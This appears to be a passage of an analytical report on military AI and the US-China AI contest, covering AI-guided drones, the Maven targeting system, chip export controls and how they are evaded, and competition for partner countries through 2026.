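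The evidence is better for a Russian drone strike that killed three civilians in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, reported that operators sent the drone towards a petrol station and left its software to choose the exact target, most likely propane tanks. The drone hit a wall and exploded. Investigators found no antennas on the drones, but did find a Jetson Orin, a small computer that Nvidia sells for a few hundred dollars. The computer was not encrypted, so they could read the terrain images used for navigation and the types of object the drone was trained to attack.

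Humans had chosen the petrol station as the target, and nothing suggests that the drone selected the people it killed. The forensic evidence comes from Ukraine, though Nvidia identified the computer as its own from photographs. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that Ukraine has tested its own fully autonomous system against fuel stores and military equipment in occupied Crimea. In Zaporizhzhia, defenders have propped plastic sheets at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition.

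### Iranian designs with foreign electronics

Russia began attacking Ukrainian cities with Iranian Shahed drones in autumn 2022, and by the following summer it was making its own version, the Geran. *Ukraine's Defence Intelligence reveals contents of new Shahed drone* (Khrystoforov, 2025) reports that in June 2025 Ukrainian forces shot down an upgraded Shahed that carried an infrared camera and a Jetson Orin computer. Russia was learning from how the Iranian drones performed, and the security company Recorded Future (2026) warns that Russian AI technology and drone tactics could now pass back to Iran.

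Most of the foreign parts are ordinary electronics. *Russia's newest strike drones still depend on Western technology* (Shumlianskyi, 2026) lists 98 foreign components from a Geran-4 shot down in August 2026, 76 of them American, and 115 from a Geran-5, 81 of them American. The US government is trying to stop the trade, so these parts don't make the United States a sponsor of Russia's drones.

China's involvement is closer to sponsorship, because Chinese manufacturers make flight computers specifically for Alabuga, the Russian complex that assembles the drones. It is unclear whether the Chinese government directs this work. The Insider's *New anti-jamming antenna on Russian Geran-4 drone* suggests that Russia buys small batches of Chinese electronics online, sees which work best under jamming and then orders those in bulk from the factory.

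Ukrainian researchers estimate that an effective countermeasure takes four to six months to develop, while Russia can modify its drones again after two or three months, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Inside the institution where Ukraine races to counter Russia's evolving drones* (2026). Russia could therefore modify a drone about twice before Ukraine can counter the original version.

### Commercial AI in the war with Iran

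The United States and Israel began a direct war against Iran on 28 February 2026. It has been the largest test so far of using commercial AI models to choose targets.

Maven puts satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals on a single map. Image-recognition models mark possible targets for a person to check. The software then ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could hit each target, taking account of distance, time and fuel, and the user can order a strike from the same screen. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes these steps. Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, lets users ask questions in ordinary language and appears to help find patterns across thousands of detections. Before the war, Maven and Claude together proposed hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked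 them, according to *Washington Post* sources cited in News' *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (2026). Cumhuriyet's *ABD ordusunun İran saldırılarında Grok kullandığı iddia edildi* (2026) reported that a senior Pentagon official said the military had also used Grok, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI.

US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war on Iran, which CSIS says is ten times what was possible before Maven. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that these included more than 2,000 command-and-control targets, 1,500 air defence targets and 1,450 industrial targets.

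These totals don't measure Maven's contribution, because the number of strikes also depends on how many aircraft and missiles are available. An earlier exercise is better evidence that Maven saves labour. In 2023–2024, about 20 people using it matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. But an exercise can't show how many mistakes Maven will make in a real war.

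The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance in Iran, according to Al-Monitor (2026). Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, had called the system "revolutionary" at Palantir's conference on 12 March. The Pentagon has requested $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system in its 2027 budget, and some NATO allies already use Maven.

On the first day of the war, a US missile hit a girls' school in the city of Minab. Klare puts the death toll at more than 170, while *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts it at 156, including 120 children. The building had once belonged to a military base, and American intelligence maps did not show that it had become a school. According to Klare, a preliminary military assessment found that the school had ended up on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision, but officials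 told *The New York Times* that human error was a more likely cause than new technology. Both accounts could be true, because software that works from an outdated map will repeat the map's errors, and a faster process leaves people less time to notice them.

By July the American commander had reportedly told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted. In late November Iran was still attacking US forces in the region and tankers in the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of the strikes with victory. An Iran-linked actor also used a commercial model, Claude, to try to target American naval forces, according to CBS News' *AI makes it "easier than ever" for adversaries to target U.S. military* (2026).

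### Whether outside supply contains wars

Supplying AI might keep a war contained, because a backer can help with software and satellite images instead of troops. The United States and Britain have supported Ukraine for more than four years without openly fighting Russia. But nuclear weapons could explain that restraint equally well, and most of the support has not involved AI.

A supplier can also restrain its partner. In 2022 explosive Ukrainian sea drones heading for Russian warships in Crimea lost their connection and washed ashore. *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* (Gupta, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX runs the Starlink satellite network, had decided not to activate service there. Musk later said he had not wanted SpaceX to be complicit in a major escalation. But Ukraine went on to sink or damage many Russian warships, some with sea drones, and Russia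 did not respond by attacking NATO, so Musk probably overestimated the danger.

There is more direct evidence that outside supply spreads weapons. Within a year of first using Iranian drones, Russia was building its own, and it later fitted them with American computers that can run AI. Ukraine learned to shoot the drones down, and in March 2026 it sent specialists to four Middle Eastern countries that wanted help against Iranian drones, according to The Straits Times' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies’ AI models*. This drew Ukraine into a second conflict as a supplier of expertise while it was still fighting Russia.

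Supplying a partner with military AI could therefore keep one war from widening but make later wars more dangerous. A government deciding whether to help a partner will probably give more weight to the current war, because it can't know who will eventually get the technology.

### When a supplier can withdraw access

A supplier's control over a system lets it restrain its partner, but can also leave the partner helpless. During the Iran war, the American firm Planet Labs stopped releasing most satellite images of the region at the White House's request, affecting customers in every country. Gupta also warns that a supplier could quietly slow a system down or substitute an older model, and the customer might struggle to prove it. That danger is still hypothetical. Enemy attacks can also cut off a partner's service, as when Iranian drones hit Amazon data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab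 Emirates.

Even the US government had trouble replacing a supplier. Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that barred using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Hours before the bombing of Iran began, President Trump gave federal agencies six months to stop using the company's technology, and the military kept using Claude in the war. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, admitted that the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor". OpenAI, Google and SpaceX have since agreed to provide models for classified networks.

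A source told *The Washington Post* that the US government could use its legal powers to keep Claude running if Anthropic tried to cut it off. A foreign army using the same model would have no such powers. Its best protection may be to control something the supplier needs, as Ukraine does with its data, or to make its own replacements. Ukraine has also developed an alternative to the Chinese Mavic drone, which both Ukrainian and Russian forces use for reconnaissance.

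### UN talks and military exemptions

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN since 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. On 21 November 2026, a conference in Geneva gave an expert group two years to develop an international instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", so the conference chose "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*.

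The International Committee of the Red Cross wants governments to ban autonomous weapons that target people directly, and those whose effects users can't sufficiently predict. The first ban would cover a Kargu-2 attacking soldiers on its own. If the Zaporizhzhia drone was aiming at propane tanks, the first ban would not cover it, but the second might. Neither ban would cover Maven as long as people approve each strike. According to DefenseScoop, the American commander in the region has said that humans will always make the final decision.

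Compliance with a ban would also be hard to verify. Investigators could read the Zaporizhzhia drone's code only because Russia had not encrypted it, and inspectors cannot tell from a Kargu-2's appearance whether it attacks autonomously. Hitoshi Nasu, the legal scholar who wrote the Lieber Institute's analysis, argued that weapons treaties work only when states share an interest in them and a weapon's drawbacks outweigh its benefits. Russia and Ukraine are both testing self-targeting drones, which suggests that neither thinks the drawbacks outweigh the benefits.

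At a summit on military AI in Spain in February 2026, 35 countries endorsed a non-binding declaration, down from roughly 60 at each of the two previous summits. The United States and China did not sign.

Civilian AI laws usually exempt military use. Article 2(3) of the EU's AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes, as the Belfer Center notes, and EU treaties leave national security to member states. South Korea's AI law and the Council of Europe's AI convention also exclude defence. The EU exemption depends on a system's use, so the Act can cover a system in a hospital but not one built on the same model in a targeting centre. A company may have to report a serious failure in the hospital to regulators, but the Act doesn't require anyone to report the same failure in the targeting centre.

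## Chip export controls and the routes around them, 2022–2026

Russia's drone makers could get Nvidia computers because these computers are cheap and widely sold. Nvidia's most powerful chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, and companies link thousands of them in data centres. The United States has tried to keep these chips from China since October 2022. Washington wrote its export rules first and then asked its allies to follow, whereas CoCom, the Western embargo committee of the Cold War, needed every member's consent to change its lists.

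### The first controls and the chips that fitted under them

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs most American export controls, released the first rule on 7 October 2022. It required a licence to send China advanced AI chips, or goods for use in Chinese supercomputers and advanced chip factories. The rule also barred Americans, wherever they were, from supporting such factories, according to Mondaq's *Expanded Export Controls On Doing Business With China* (2022). It extended to some goods that foreign companies make with American technology. This mattered because Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes Nvidia's chips, relies on American equipment.

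A chip needed a licence only if it reached both a limit on computing performance and a limit on the speed at which it exchanged data with other chips. BIS measures performance by multiplying a chip's operations per second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each operation, and calls the result total processing performance (TPP). Nvidia's A100 could do 624 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP was 624 × 8 = 4,992, just above the limit of 4,800. It exchanged 600 gigabytes of data a second, exactly the other limit. Nvidia cut that speed to 400 gigabytes a second and sold the modified chip in China as the A800. It later turned the more powerful H100 into the H800 in the same way.

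Neither chip lost computing speed for AI work. Slower links make it harder to train one model on many chips at once, but good engineers can reduce how much data the chips exchange. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported training V3, the base model for R1, on 2,048 H800s in about two months.

In October 2023 BIS dropped link speed as a criterion for restricting chips. It kept the performance limit and added a limit on performance density, which is performance divided by chip area. According to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023), BIS wanted to stop buyers from combining many smaller chips to match the power of a restricted one. The revision also required licences for exports to dozens more countries and to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operate.

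Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of about 2,370, which was 15% of the H100's and just under the 2,400 limit for chips of its density. But it could read its memory faster than an H100. When a model answers users, chips often spend more time waiting for data than calculating, so the H20 was good at this work.

In December 2024, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted sales to China of high-bandwidth memory and 24 types of chipmaking equipment, and added 140 entries to its list of restricted companies, according to RCR Wireless' *US further limits China's chip advancements* (2024). These measures mainly hurt Chinese companies trying to make their own AI chips. Nvidia's H20 chip, which came with its memory already attached, stayed on sale until April 2025, when the US government required a licence for it too. That summer the government allowed sales to resume in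 exchange for 15% of Nvidia's revenue from them. By then Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the chip.

In December 2025 President Trump went further, saying that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, which has more than six times the H20's TPP. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial for such sales with case-by-case review. Applicants must show that the exports will not leave American customers short, that the buyer screens its own customers, and that an independent American laboratory has tested the chips. The United States was now considering licences for a chip with three times the performance of the A100, which it had barred when the controls began a little over three years earlier. By then Nvidia had released the B300, which has more than three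 times the H200's performance.

### Purchases through intermediaries

A Chinese company that can't legally import a chip can get someone else to buy it. For example, a trading firm orders servers for a data centre in a country where it needs no licence, then ships them on to China. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000.

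Established companies have broken the rules as well. In 2021 and 2022 the American firm Applied Materials sent chipmaking machines to its Korean subsidiary for assembly and then on to a restricted Chinese customer without a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *News and Updates* (2026) values the machines at about $126 million. In February 2026 the company agreed to pay about $252 million, twice that value and the most the law allows.

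Even that maximum may not deter a seller who expects to get away with it. Suppose a seller makes a profit of 40 on an illegal sale of 100 and would pay a penalty of 200 if caught. The sale is worthwhile on average as long as the chance of a penalty is below 40 ÷ 200, or 20%. If scarcity raises the profit to 80, that threshold rises to 40%. Prison sentences increase the risk for individuals, but a shell company can close before anyone fines it.

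Chinese firms also design AI chips and order them from factories abroad. In 2024 analysts took apart a Huawei processor and found a chip made by TSMC, which was not allowed to supply Huawei. TSMC had made matching chips for another Chinese designer, Sophgo, which denied having any business with Huawei. The US Bureau of Industry and Security responded with *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which required factories to presume that certain advanced chips were restricted unless they could show otherwise.

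The best-known suspected intermediary is Megaspeed, a Singapore company that the US Commerce Department has been investigating since 2024. It bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and built data centres throughout Southeast Asia, according to The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia's tech ambitions*. US officials suspect that it passed some of these chips to buyers in China, but Nvidia said in 2025 that it had found no reason to believe this.

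In November 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned over a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. The resignation affected policy, though it is not evidence of where the chips went. Huang had been the industry's most prominent opponent of chip controls on China, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026). The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, also came under intense pressure for not acting sooner.

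### Renting chips in Southeast Asia

A Chinese developer can train a model on chips in another country by renting time on them and controlling them over the internet. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips as American controls tightened. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a discussion from January 2025, the analyst Dylan Patel said that Malaysia had been adding about three gigawatts of data centre capacity over a few years. That was roughly what Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. Patel attributed much of the growth to Chinese companies, including ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

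The 2023 revision required a licence for chips destined "for an entity" headquartered in China, but it didn't expressly address rentals. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had earlier advised that its rules didn't cover providing computing capacity, because the provider ships nothing to the user. Many companies therefore treated rental as legal. A Chinese firm's Malaysian subsidiary needed a licence to buy the chips but could apparently rent them from a Malaysian owner without one.

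BIS narrowed this gap slowly. In May 2025 it warned that supplying chips to train models for Chinese companies could be a sign of prohibited military-intelligence or weapons uses. In May 2026 it confirmed that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries still needed licences to receive chips. But data centres that had already received chips without a valid licence could keep using them for the time being, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement* (2026).

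The United States has more control over chips that Chinese developers rent abroad than over chips smuggled into China. A rented chip in Malaysia stays in a country that wants to keep buying American technology, so the United States can press its owner to cut off a customer later, while a smuggled chip in China is useful to its new owner until it wears out. Closing the rental route could therefore reduce American control if Chinese developers replace rented chips with smuggled ones.

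### The worldwide rule of January 2025

In its last days in office, the Biden administration tried to curb both the smuggling and the rental of advanced AI chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* required a licence to send these chips almost anywhere in the world. Eighteen close partners of the United States could still buy them with few limits. China and other countries under American arms embargoes remained almost completely shut out. Most other countries faced a national quota of roughly 50,000 advanced chips through 2027, though trusted companies had ways to get more. The rule also covered the trained parameters of the most advanced closed AI models.

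A small buyer could import 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. Anyone building a large cluster in Malaysia would have had to tell BIS about it, whether the eventual user was Malaysian or Chinese. The rule was thorough as a result, but it also restricted many countries that had done nothing wrong.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule. On 13 May, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, and it gave no plans for a replacement, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025). Older controls on China stayed in force. The administration took eighteen months to write new controls for third countries, and in that time billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips went to data centres that Chinese AI companies used, according to The Korea Times' *US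 to curb China's access to AI chips*.

### Rare earths and the Busan truce

China's early responses to the chip controls were fairly small. In 2023 it barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying chips from the American company Micron, and it began requiring licences for exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics. In December 2024, a day after the American controls on memory chips, it banned exports of both metals and of antimony to the United States.

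Rare earths gave Beijing much more leverage. In April 2025, after Trump sharply raised tariffs, China began requiring licences to export seven of them and magnets containing them. Supplies fell, and some car factories abroad stopped work within weeks. The United States retaliated by restricting chip-design software, then lifted those restrictions in July as part of a deal to restore mineral supplies. The deal used an export control as a bargaining chip, although American officials had long described such controls as a matter of national security that was not negotiable.

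On 29 September BIS extended its restricted list to cover any company at least half owned by companies already on it. BIS said this closed a loophole that let a listed firm trade through a subsidiary with another name. China saw the rule as a large escalation because it covered thousands of companies overnight. On 9 October Beijing announced controls on five more rare earths and claimed the right to license foreign products in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of the value. The claim copied the American practice of controlling foreign goods made with American technology. Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff the next day.

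Trump and Xi agreed to a truce in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October. China suspended its October controls for a year and soon afterwards suspended its ban on sending gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. It kept the licensing requirements it had introduced in April. The United States suspended its new ownership rule until 9 November 2026 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025), and PolicyRisk's *Three Chinese Chipmakers Lose Their Special U.S. Export Privileges* (2026) lists a later extension.

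China responded to a US rule about corporate ownership by threatening factories around the world, and the United States suspended the rule within six weeks. This is strong evidence that the threat worked, although Washington also wanted relief from other parts of the trade war. According to the Business Times, the two countries then reached a tacit understanding that the United States would hold off on new technology restrictions while China kept exporting minerals. Neither side seems to have been fully satisfied. In early November 2026, American officials complained to Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng that rare-earth magnets were arriving more slowly and in smaller quantities than they had expected.

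### The rule of 16 November 2026

The US Bureau of Industry and Security again presented a new rule as closing a loophole. It released the rule on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen summit, and said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it and directed its release. The law firm WilmerHale takes this unusual statement as a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue the rule.

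| Part of the rule | What needs a licence | Main exemptions |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres outside the United States | Advanced AI chips and servers for sites that provide more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo | Computing used only to recommend products or content, if the exporter reports it |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil | Any shipment of these chips or servers to or within the country | Recipients with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States, with monthly reports |
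| United Arab Emirates | Most shipments, though officials presume approval | Recipients already on an approved list |
| Chip factories and packaging firms | Transfers of certain advanced chips, if BIS has neither approved nor authorised their designer | Approved or authorised designers |

The rule took effect on 19 November, when BIS published it in the Federal Register, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Data centres that already provide this much computing to Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after publication, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. The Straits Times mistakenly gave that deadline as the date the rule takes effect. Shipments already on their way could go ahead if they arrived within 30 days. Companies can comment until 19 January 2027, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*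 (2026), and BIS could still change the rule in response.

An exporter needs a licence if it knows that a data centre is putting chips to a prohibited use, and American export law counts awareness of a high probability of such use as knowledge. The seller must obtain the data centre's checks on its own customers, including who owns or controls them. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the law presumes that the seller knew of a prohibited use unless the seller resolves the doubt first. A data centre that bought its chips legally still needs permission if it later starts providing too much computing to a Chinese company. The rule also covers customers from other countries who train models for Chinese companies or provide models to them.

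BIS also gave the 2023 rule a broad new reading. It now says the rule has always required a licence when a Chinese company is the buyer or uses more than half of a data centre's computing, and it urges companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. Companies that relied on its earlier advice could reasonably object. They may also argue that BIS lacks the power to regulate remote computing, since BIS had supported a bill to grant that power, which Congress had not passed.

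By National Law Review's calculation, 758 H100s or 223 of the newer B300s would exceed the limit of 12 million TPP. DeepSeek says training V3 took about 2.8 million chip-hours. A company with 757 H100s, one short of needing a licence, could do the same amount of computing in about 3,700 hours, or five months. That would be much too slow for a frontier model in late 2026, but it is enough for a good deal of research. A company could also rent several clusters of this size from unconnected owners and use them separately to serve customers. It couldn't easily use them together to train one model, because the rule adds up the capacity of linked sites.

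Data centres inside the United States are another gap. The rule doesn't cover chips installed there because they have never left the country, so Chinese companies can still rent them, although The Straits Times reports that American cloud companies are unlikely to risk serving direct Chinese rivals. The exemption for recommendation systems is uncertain. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the rule's operative text exempts these systems, but its introduction gives them only 90 days before they need a licence. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) adds that the rule doesn't explain how officials will decide on applications, or what happens to a data centre still waiting for an answer when the 90 days run out.

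Chinese developers had come to depend on rented compute. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had estimated that rented data centres abroad would provide nearly a third of China's advanced compute by the end of 2027, and smuggled chips another 7%. If the rule ended half of that rental, China would have about a sixth less advanced compute than forecast, and smuggling would have to more than triple to make up the difference.

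### How Beijing has answered

China's foreign ministry condemned the rule the next day, saying it went against the two sides' consensus, and promised "necessary measures". At the summit two days later, both governments kept chips out of their public remarks. Beijing could retaliate simply by letting its suspension of the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony expire on 27 November, which would restore the ban. Brian Wong, a scholar at the University of Hong Kong, expected a targeted response that would leave the truce in place.

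China had also been adding to its legal powers. It adopted new supply-chain laws during 2026 and took trade countermeasures in August. In October it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. The draft would restrict deploying certain models abroad but still let foreigners use them through websites, apps and programming interfaces. The United States restricted remote access a month later. China's commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance.

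These steps are a clear case of indirect escalation. In 2022 the dispute concerned a few types of chip and the machines that make them. By 2026 it also involved rare earths, chip-design software, corporate ownership, data centres in Southeast Asia and AI models. The two governments extended the dispute to all these areas while meeting regularly and describing their relations as stable.

### Whether the controls slow China down or make it independent

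There is good evidence that the controls have made compute scarcer in China. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not money. The head of BIS told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, while Nvidia was making millions. By Späth's figures, China has only a fifth as much AI compute as the United States. Chinese companies also pay smugglers' prices and build data centres in Malaysia to get chips, which they wouldn't do if they could easily replace those chips at home.

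Critics of the controls argue that they create customers for China's own chipmakers. Nvidia had about 95% of the Chinese market for advanced AI chips before the controls, and in October 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that its share had fallen to zero. Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers could sell almost everything they made and use the revenue to improve. Investors seem to have expected the November rule to hurt Chinese AI developers and help Chinese chipmakers. The day after its release, shares in the developers MiniMax and Z.AI fell by more than 6%, while those of the chipmaker SMIC rose by as much as 9%.

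Beijing wanted independence from foreign chips long before 2022, and set up its first national chip fund in 2014. It has also discouraged Chinese companies from buying chips when Washington allowed the sale, as with the H20. This suggests that lifting the controls now would not win back the whole market for US chipmakers. The controls on chipmaking equipment and memory also make it harder for China to replace foreign chips, because they limit how many it can produce.

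Much of the disagreement about chip controls is about how soon the compute will matter. Suppose a country could import 100 units of compute a year, and an embargo leaves it with the 50 it can make itself. If its own industry then adds 10 units a year, it falls short by 50, 40, 30, 20 and 10 over five years, a total of 150. In the sixth year it makes all 100 units itself, and a threat to cut off its supply no longer works. People who expect the decisive advances in AI within those five years will think the embargo worthwhile, while those who expect a contest lasting decades may think the seller has given up a customer and a source of pressure for a short delay. Wong says China's priority is to stop depending on the United States within two to three years.

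## Competition for partner countries, 2023–2026

The United States and China each want other countries to build AI on American or Chinese technology, respectively. The United States mainly offers advanced chips. In return, it asks partner countries to keep those chips from Chinese companies, give up some Chinese equipment and, since 2025, invest heavily in the United States. China offers loans, training and models that anyone can download, and it sets fewer written conditions. It gains customers and perhaps some support in international talks on AI regulation.

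### The dispute over Huawei's 5G networks

From 2018, American officials urged other governments to keep Huawei out of their 5G mobile networks, warning that Beijing could use the company's equipment for spying or sabotage. Australia banned it that year. Britain decided in January 2020 that Huawei could supply up to 35% of the less sensitive parts of its networks. In May the United States restricted Huawei's access to chips made with American technology, which did more to change British officials' minds than two years of warnings had. In July Britain told operators to remove Huawei's 5G equipment by the end of 2027, and officials said they could no longer vouch for equipment that Huawei would have to redesign around other chips.

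Many poorer countries kept buying from Huawei because its equipment was cheap and often came with Chinese state loans, and because no American company sold a complete alternative. The United States had a much better product to offer in AI.

### How the Emirates and Saudi Arabia got their chips

The United Arab Emirates was one of the countries that kept using Huawei equipment. In December 2021 it suspended talks on buying American F-35 fighters, partly because Washington wanted safeguards against Chinese spying. Chips later gave the United States more leverage over the country than the fighters had.

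G42 is an Abu Dhabi technology company whose chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the Emirates' national security adviser. It had used Huawei equipment and invested in Chinese companies. By late 2023 it wanted large numbers of Nvidia chips, for which it needed American licences. In December 2023 its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the *Financial Times* that G42 was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides. In February 2024 the company said it had sold its stakes in Chinese companies.

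Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024, and its president joined G42's board. The two companies signed a binding agreement on security and the responsible use of AI, which they negotiated in consultation with the US and UAE governments. G42 had announced its break with Huawei four months earlier, and Abu Dhabi already had plenty of money, so the prospect of getting chips probably mattered more to it than the investment did.

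President Trump visited the Gulf in May 2025, the same week his administration dropped the worldwide chip rule. The United States and the Emirates announced a data centre campus in Abu Dhabi that would eventually use five gigawatts of power. Reuters reported a preliminary understanding that the Emirates could import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, a fifth of them for G42 and the rest for American companies operating there. The Emirates promised to protect the chips better against diversion and to pay for data centres in the United States at least as large as those it was building at home. In Saudi Arabia, the state-owned company Humain announced a first order of 18,000 Nvidia chips, with several hundred thousand to follow over five years.

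In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting requirements.

In July 2026 the department went further and let the Emirati government and approved companies import advanced chips without individual licences. Earlier administrations had refused this for fear that the technology would leak to China, according to Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology*. The Emirates joined a group of favoured countries that includes NATO members but not Israel or Saudi Arabia. It is the only member of the group outside all the multilateral export control regimes, according to The Straits Times' *US makes it easier to export certain military items, AI chips*. The department cited the Emirates' help in the war against Iran, its trade with the United States and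 its investments there, worth more than $1 trillion. It also cited an Emirati commitment to prevent diversion, but most of these reasons have little to do with keeping the chips from Chinese buyers.

G42's own approval lasts only 270 days and expires in April 2027. It must then either become a "U.S. company" or apply to stay on the list, according to Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A*. Washington set these terms less than four years after asking G42 to remove Chinese equipment.

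### Chinese loans, training and a tender in Egypt

AidData, a research lab at William & Mary in the United States, has found Chinese official grants or loans for projects that use or enable AI in at least 77 low- and middle-income countries. The Korea Times' *As US and China form AI blocs, countries are increasingly torn* lists Nigeria, Zambia, Ghana, Bangladesh, Senegal, Cameroon and Kenya among the top recipients.

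Beijing doesn't publish a full list of the projects it pays for, so AidData generally reconstructs its finance from contracts, debt records, official statements and news reports. This method misses undisclosed projects, so the figure is a minimum. The category is also broad, since a project that "enables" AI could be a data centre or a fibre-optic cable that carries very little AI traffic. A count of countries also gives a small grant the same weight as a huge loan. The figure is good evidence that China's AI finance reaches many countries, but it doesn't measure how much AI the money has bought.

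China also offers training. In July 2026 President Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI courses and seminars over five years, according to Financial Express' *What is WAICO?*. That is a fairly modest 1,000 or so a year for the whole developing world. He also promised to work with groups such as the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations to set up centres for applying AI.

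Chinese companies have begun to offer complete data centres abroad, equipped with Chinese chips. *US-China AI Rivalry Escalates in Egypt* (2026), an opinion article, describes a contest over an Egyptian government tender for an AI data centre. Huawei bid jointly with iFlyTek, a Chinese speech-recognition company under American sanctions. Their offer reportedly included Huawei's Ascend 950 chips, facilities for the army and security services, and software that would identify people and vehicles using the national population database. American officials promoted American suppliers instead, arguing that their chips were more efficient and that Huawei couldn't make enough of its own. According to the article, the contest was still open at the end of August.

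An opinion article is weak evidence for the details of a bid, but the American argument about supply is plausible. China doesn't make enough advanced chips for its own companies, so each chip that Huawei sends to Cairo leaves one fewer for Chinese developers. The Chinese government might still accept that loss for a single showcase project. It probably can't support large-scale exports of AI chips until Chinese factories produce many more of them.

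### Open-weight models as an export

China can export models much more easily than chips. Suppose a software company in Nairobi downloads an open-weight Chinese model, runs it on rented servers and trains it further on Swahili text. It accepts a licence but doesn't sign a contract with the developer, which may never learn that the company exists. Once its engineers have built products around the model, switching to another takes work. They will probably look first at the same developer's next release, which gives the developer influence without sales staff, loans or diplomacy.

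That influence is limited because a developer can't switch off a copy that someone has already downloaded, so Beijing can't threaten the Kenyan company the way Washington can threaten a buyer of chips. But Beijing could stop the next release, and old models lose value quickly. Outlook Business' *China Or US?* reports that China has been considering limits on foreign access to some of its most advanced models.

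Price is a large part of the appeal of Chinese models. According to AI Central's *Tug-of-War*, models from DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba cost roughly 60–90% less per token (the small unit of text by which developers charge) than the best American ones. Reliability became another reason to choose them on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department, citing national security, ordered the American developer Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The suspension lasted about eighteen days. Even some American customers reacted, including the start-up Lindy, which moved all its traffic to DeepSeek.

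On OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models, Chinese models' share of American companies' usage rose from about 11% to more than 30%, with a peak of 46%. The suspension can't explain the whole increase, because the 11% dates from before February, and cheaper and better Chinese models would have won customers anyway. But foreign governments could see that access to the best American models might end overnight for reasons unrelated to them.

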